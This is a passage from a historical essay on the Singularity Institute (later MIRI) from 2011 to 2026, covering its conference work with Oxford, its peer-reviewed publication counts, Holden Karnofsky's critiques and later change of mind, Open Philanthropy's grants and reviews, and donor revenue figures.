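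The sum was much smaller than the large prizes in the 2011 plan, and only a twentieth of the grant to Briggs. The winner, Hibbard, became a research associate in the same month, which could raise doubts about how independent the judging was. But he was not an obvious choice for favoritism, since he had published a critique of the institute's ideas on Friendly AI as early as 2003 and continued to disagree with the institute. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he said he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that served its rich and powerful owners at everyone else's expense.

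Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that the prize-winning paper had been "largely forgotten". But he felt vindicated because he found very similar ideas in a new book by Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers.

### How much was Oxford's doing

Safety was a much bigger part of the program in 2012 than in 2011. In the summary of the January 2011 talks, only Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed it. AGI-Impacts had eleven papers and two keynote talks, mostly about risk, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal issue. AGI-12 was still overwhelmingly about building AGI. Of the 38 contributed talks listed in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, only Hibbard's two were plainly about safety, although one of the four keynotes, by Bostrom, was about how to control a superintelligence.

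The Future of Humanity Institute was responsible for most of this change. Its staff chose the papers for AGI-Impacts, ran the event and arranged the journal issue, while AGI-12 had its own organizing committee. Dewey also helped with AGI-Impacts, but as a member of the Oxford staff. Müller thanks two sponsors, a European research network and an organization called Saving Homo Sapiens. The Singularity Institute contributed a few talks and the $1,000.

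But AGI researchers wanted the meeting too. Müller wrote that they had started the collaboration and that the vast majority of AGI-12's 150 or so participants also came to AGI-Impacts. Those participants got in free and AGI-12 had scheduled nothing else for those afternoons, so the journal issue is better evidence of interest than the attendance. Ben Goertzel wrote about how an AGI might keep its benevolent goals while it improves itself. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who had presented technical work at AGI-12, proposed that an agent like AIXI learn its values from more mature systems instead of pursuing rewards. Dewey had raised much the same problem at AGI-11, and now people trying to build AGI were working on it.

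Members of the institute also spoke at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber worked. Steunebrink (2012) invited colleagues there to a half-hour talk by four institute members on December 14, with discussions on AI safety in the afternoon, though snow delayed the visitors. The next AGI conference was in Beijing the following summer. The Future of Humanity Institute planned no Winter Intelligence conference for 2013 because it was busy with new projects.

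## How many papers appeared, and how outsiders judged the institute

In 2012 Muehlhauser backed up his favorite statistic with a list on Less Wrong. The list had five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's fellows and associates for 2000 to 2011, and eight that he expected in 2012. Several of those were delayed, so he added a second list of the papers that had come out. It also had eight papers, but only four were on the first list.

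### The publication count

| | 2000–2011 | Expected in 2012 | Published in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Conference papers | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Book chapters | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| By paid staff | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| By research associates | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Muehlhauser was right about the total, though the earlier record was easy to beat. Before 2011, the institute had published only three peer-reviewed pieces, all book chapters by Yudkowsky. The two conference papers were short ones by Yudkowsky and Dewey for AGI-11.

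The clearest improvement was in journals. The institute had no journal articles before 2012, and all four that Muehlhauser expected came out on time. The late papers were all book chapters, including both of his own. Four conference papers added to the total: Armstrong and Sotala's study of predictions, Dewey's theorem, and the two Hibbard presented in Oxford.

Muehlhauser had warned that the paid staff alone might only match past years, with four publications. They did publish four in 2012, but only one, Shulman and Bostrom's, was among the four staff papers in his forecast. Sotala wrote the other three, one of them with Armstrong, and joined the staff only late that year. The people on the payroll when Muehlhauser made his forecast therefore published only one peer-reviewed paper in 2012, and it had an Oxford coauthor.

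A stricter count would include only papers written by people who already had some tie to the institute. It would exclude Sotala's two journal articles and Hibbard's two conference papers, leaving three or four papers for 2012, depending on when Fox became an associate. The total for 2000 to 2011 would fall to four, because Dewey probably submitted his AGI-11 paper before he became an associate. On this count, the institute published about as much in 2012 as in the previous twelve years. That is still a large increase, but the numbers are so small that one more late paper would have changed the comparison.

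Muehlhauser also named six papers for 2013, this time calling them only "supposedly" forthcoming. The three Springer chapters came out that year, but both papers with Bostrom were late. Although publishers probably caused most of these delays, a donor who relied on the forecasts would have been too optimistic two years in a row.

Most of the institute's writing still had no outside review. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had published more than 30 research papers. Muehlhauser's lists include only 13 peer-reviewed publications since 2000.

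### Karnofsky's verdict in 2012

At least half of the year's papers had yet to appear when Karnofsky posted his long assessment, which Timelines dates to May 11, 2012. GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Karnofsky said that, given the institute's finances, withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating. He suggested that people who cared about human extinction put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. His colleagues agreed with the decision not to recommend the institute, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

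His best-known argument was that advanced AI might be a tool instead of an agent. He also doubted that AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Specialized programs were already overtaking people in one area after another, and he thought they might change the world so much that any earlier theory of Friendly AI would be useless. Some of the institute's work reminded him of "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

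Muehlhauser answered in July that part of a Friendly AI team's job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant. He also said that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a sudden jump, because machines that people can copy and modify easily would come to dominate the economy even without one, and they might not do what people want. This is a good argument, but Karnofsky could hardly have known that it was the institute's main one, since the chapter people had sent him as the best statement of the institute's position was called "Intelligence Explosion".

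Karnofsky was just as critical of the organization, writing that its "per-person output in terms of publications seems low". The final count for 2012 supports this. He also wrote that the core staff seemed to spend more time on Less Wrong posts and rationality training than on AI. He wanted better endorsements, too. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but from hearing them speak he thought that both disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted innovation in general to go faster, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the institute for the sake of the Summit.

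He had a better opinion of the new managers. He thought Muehlhauser and Helm were "a step forward" in their interest in transparency and in testing their own rationality, and he expected some improvement. But they were so new that he judged the institute mainly on its record.

Muehlhauser had already accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence. In his July reply, he also agreed that it lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had never tried very hard to get them. He wrote that it published less than the Future of Humanity Institute and lacked its university credibility. He explained the low research output by saying that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of brilliant mathematicians, so the institute had first had to build a movement that could provide them. This explains why it had solved few hard problems,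 but not why it had so few introductory papers, which Muehlhauser was by then trying to produce with remote researchers.

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and after reading the replies he still wasn't persuaded. He granted that some of his criticisms were weaker if the institute's mission was broad enough to include anything that might reduce the risk from AI. But he thought a charity with a broad mission had to be more impressive, because donors had fewer specific results to check. The main evidence of impressiveness he found in the replies was Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, the *Harry Potter* fan fiction and the Summit, none of which was a research paper. He had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough.

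### The 2013 strategy conversation

Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again on October 27, 2013. He brought two young scientists from Stanford, the computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt and the biophysicist Dario Amodei, who had commented on a draft of the 2012 post and later became head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI had been putting out monthly reports and newsletters for almost two years. According to MIRI's transcript (2014), Karnofsky began by admitting that the three visitors often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why.

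Muehlhauser said he had moved MIRI from strategy papers to technical research at the start of 2013 because he thought that nobody else would do the technical work, and that only people trying to build safe systems could answer some questions about strategy. Technical problems also attracted more capable people and interested academics more. He added that other groups were now doing much of the institute's earlier work, including rationality training and strategy research.

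The visitors disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to make an AI safe. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust and that methods built on logic were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions in which it had been tested. If you make a thousand draws from a barrel without a failure, you can be fairly confident about the next draw from the same barrel. But an AI that becomes far more intelligent and rewrites its own code is in a situation nobody has tested.

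They also discussed the AI that fills the universe with smiling faces, the main example in Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt and Amodei thought this whole class of failures was implausible. Their doubts count for more than a casual critic's because both were technically trained and cared enough about AI risk to spend a day on it.

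Steinhardt and Amodei thought MIRI could interest academics by describing its problems in ordinary English, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought this happened so rarely that MIRI would have to solve a problem halfway, or even 80 percent of the way, before handing it to anyone else. Several of the 2012 papers described problems in ordinary English, and few academics had taken those problems up, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. However, the institute had put most of those papers where computer scientists were unlikely to see them.

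### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to think that the institute was right about the basic problem. He gives his reasons in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a document from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization that grew out of a GiveWell project. In September 2016 he published a shorter version, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, on the organization's blog (Karnofsky 2016).

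In 2012 he had assumed that any really important subject has a community of experts, so if AI experts ignored the institute, they presumably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in the field. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have specific reasons for dismissing the risk.

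The biggest change came in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message was very similar to what the institute had been saying "without much success", but put more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead the book got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and noticed that none of the researchers used his own argument about tools and agents. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 then convinced him that the experts had no hidden counterarguments.

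Progress in AI also weakened his old argument. He had guessed that programmers would generally be able to see how an AI reached its answers, but deep learning, in which a large network learns from examples, made that look much harder. Reinforcement learning might make it easier to build a good agent than a good tool.

The last item on Karnofsky's list is that MIRI had improved its operations, especially its focus, so Muehlhauser's management made some difference to him, but not a large one. The list doesn't mention any of the institute's papers. Elsewhere in the document, Karnofsky praises Shulman's reasoning and critical reading of the literature, but he formed that opinion by getting to know Shulman better and doesn't connect it with the article on evolution.

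In 2011 Karnofsky had asked the institute for impressive achievements because he couldn't judge its ideas directly, and its publications were supposed to help it pass that test. By 2016 he had largely given up the test. He thought that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such questions. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

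The institute still deserves some credit for what changed his mind. Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that Bostrom's coming book would cover only a small part of what researchers at the two institutes had worked out in conversation. If so, some of the institute's ideas reached the public through a famous Oxford philosopher rather than its own papers. This fits Muehlhauser's 2011 view that it was easier to influence academics who already knew how to publish.

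### The 2016 grant and its reviewers

In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, the largest it had received. The three people responsible for the decision were Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey. Beckstead had helped Muehlhauser plan how to produce papers in 2012, and Dewey had been one of the institute's first research associates.

Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent the four written ones to its technical advisors, who included Steinhardt, Amodei and another former associate, Paul Christiano. It had also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program.

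Overall, the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a proof-checking program can reason about its own reliability. After talking to its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

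Open Philanthropy's review is the most thorough outside review of MIRI's research from these years, but it covers only work from 2015 and 2016. Open Philanthropy left out older papers partly because Christiano might have worked on them. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more discussion than time allowed. A sympathetic reader could take that as a fair warning about unfamiliar mathematics, though a skeptic would reply that MIRI could have said the same of bad work.

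The grant was partly a reward for past work. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with being among the first to describe the value alignment problem in detail, and dated this work to as early as 2001. At that time, ten years before Muehlhauser arrived, the institute simply posted its papers online. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but the review persuaded it to give less.

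Open Philanthropy later became more generous. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced another $2,652,500 over two. These grants show how much MIRI had progressed since Karnofsky told people not to donate, but they came too late to be more than weak evidence about the papers of 2011 and 2012.

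### Academic researchers

The institute's most visible academic success came before Muehlhauser's time. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, published in December 2009 according to Timelines, discusses Friendly AI and cites Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser was proud that it gave several pages to AI risk while ignoring machine ethics, a much larger academic field. Most computer science students who heard of Friendly AI in 2012 probably heard of it from this textbook.

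The papers of 2011 and 2012 had a smaller audience. Hibbard used Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter before it was in print, and Armstrong took up Dewey's value learners, but both men had ties to the institute or its Oxford partner. The publisher counted 21 citations of Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper by 2024, which is modest for thirteen years. That count probably understates the paper's influence, since many readers would have cited the longer online version. Recent citations are also weak evidence of what academics thought in 2012, because far more people now write about AI safety.

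Better evidence comes from what AI researchers still didn't know two years later. Karnofsky heard from friends in the field that many of the points in *Superintelligence* were new to their colleagues. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made some of the same points in a chapter that appeared as a preprint in early 2012 and in a Springer book in 2013. If researchers first met these points in 2014, the chapter had not reached them.

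In the discussion of Karnofsky's 2012 post, a Less Wrong reader told Muehlhauser that his papers had seemed "fluffy" because they argued for things the reader thought obvious, such as that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100. The reader had therefore tended to think of them as outreach more than research. But the reader thought that publications could still help the institute a lot, even if they contained nothing new, by turning its staff into the experts whom journalists call and conferences invite.

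This judgment seems about right for Muehlhauser's two chapters, which collect and explain existing arguments. He left original research off his own list of reasons for writing papers. But it is unfair to Shulman and Bostrom's article, which found a flaw in a standard argument, and to Dewey's and Hibbard's papers, which proposed new designs. To work as outreach to AI researchers, Muehlhauser's chapters needed to reach people who did not already think human-level AI was likely, and most of those people were not reading books about the singularity.

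The institute's manner may also have put off some readers. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Some researchers avoided safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. In March 2011 Muehlhauser had wanted to solve this problem by writing in the field's own language. Five years later MIRI still had only limited contact with mainstream academia.

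### Donors

Donors were the audience whose support grew most quickly. ProPublica gives these figures from the tax filings, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Program income | Asset sales | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $0 | $915,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $0 | $946,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 |
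| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 | –$129,000 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 |
| 2015 | $1,584,000 | $22,000 | $4,000 | $1,659,000 | $1,653,000 |
| 2016 | $2,278,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 | $2,359,000 | $1,765,000 |

Contributions are the best measure of what donors thought, because total revenue includes ticket sales and one-time gains. In 2012 Karnofsky advised people not to give, and he hoped the institute would lose some support if it couldn't or wouldn't answer his objections. But contributions rose by half that year, to their highest level since at least 2010, and had doubled by 2013.

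One or two rich donors could account for most of the $342,000 rise in 2012. Thiel had given $250,000 in a single earlier year, and the filings summarized by ProPublica don't show who gave what. The institute did use its publications to raise money, repeating the comparison with all past years in its newsletters, but its management and fundraising had also improved.

Many donors first heard of the institute through something other than its research. Timelines says that several of the larger donors found it through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction. A staff member who asked new donors and workshop participants how they had heard of MIRI got that answer most often. The research may still have persuaded some of these people to give. But if they already trusted Yudkowsky's judgment, they would have had little use for peer review.

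The institute sold the Summit in December 2012, which probably explains part of the money listed under asset sales in 2012 or 2013. It put most of the proceeds in a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The sale also explains why program income almost disappeared. Total revenue grew by 73 percent in 2012 but contributions grew by 51 percent, so total revenue overstates the growth in the institute's support.

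### Other causes of the change

Several other things were changing around the time Muehlhauser took over, and some would have helped the institute even if it had published nothing. Timelines credits him with turning the organization around and improving its reputation with donors. It mentions the new name, the move to research, and better relations with AI researchers and effective altruists, people who try to find the most useful ways to do good.

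Giving up the Summit and the rationality training answered Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI. When the institute announced the change in December 2012, Muehlhauser told supporters that it had built a large enough community: "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." Expenses fell by almost half the next year while contributions kept rising. The rise in contributions is a good sign of donors' confidence, because the new Center for Applied Rationality was raising money separately and no longer brought in gifts for MIRI. The change in focus, rather than the papers, may explain that confidence, but it was also a result of Muehlhauser's management.

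The mathematical workshops probably did more for MIRI's standing among academics than its 2012 publications did. MIRI held the first workshop in November 2012 and three more between April and September 2013. By October 2013, Christiano had given a talk at Harvard on the first workshop's result and was writing it up for a journal. When Muehlhauser said that academics took more interest in technical research than in strategy research, he was comparing the workshops with the kind of paper he had spent 2012 producing. He had good reason to want those papers to succeed, which makes his judgment more credible.

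Bostrom's book and the progress in deep learning came too late to explain why contributions doubled between 2011 and 2013. Karnofsky attributed most of his own change of view to them. They may also have helped MIRI with later donors, since AI risk was no longer an eccentric subject by 2015. Contributions passed $5 million in 2017 and reached nearly $26 million in 2021, when far more people were worried about AI than in Muehlhauser's time.

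### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, gives almost the same mission as the 2011 plan, but MIRI's work is now very different. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that further development of AI would lead to human extinction by default, and had made AI policy and public communication its priorities. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI had returned to persuading the public, which Muehlhauser thought in 2012 it had already done sufficiently.

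A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) asked how confident MIRI was that an organization built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. Donors gave MIRI only $595,907 in 2024, less than in 2011, while it spent $6.5 million. The low donations may reflect doubts about the new direction, but MIRI also had less need to ask for money because it still had $15.2 million at the end of the year.
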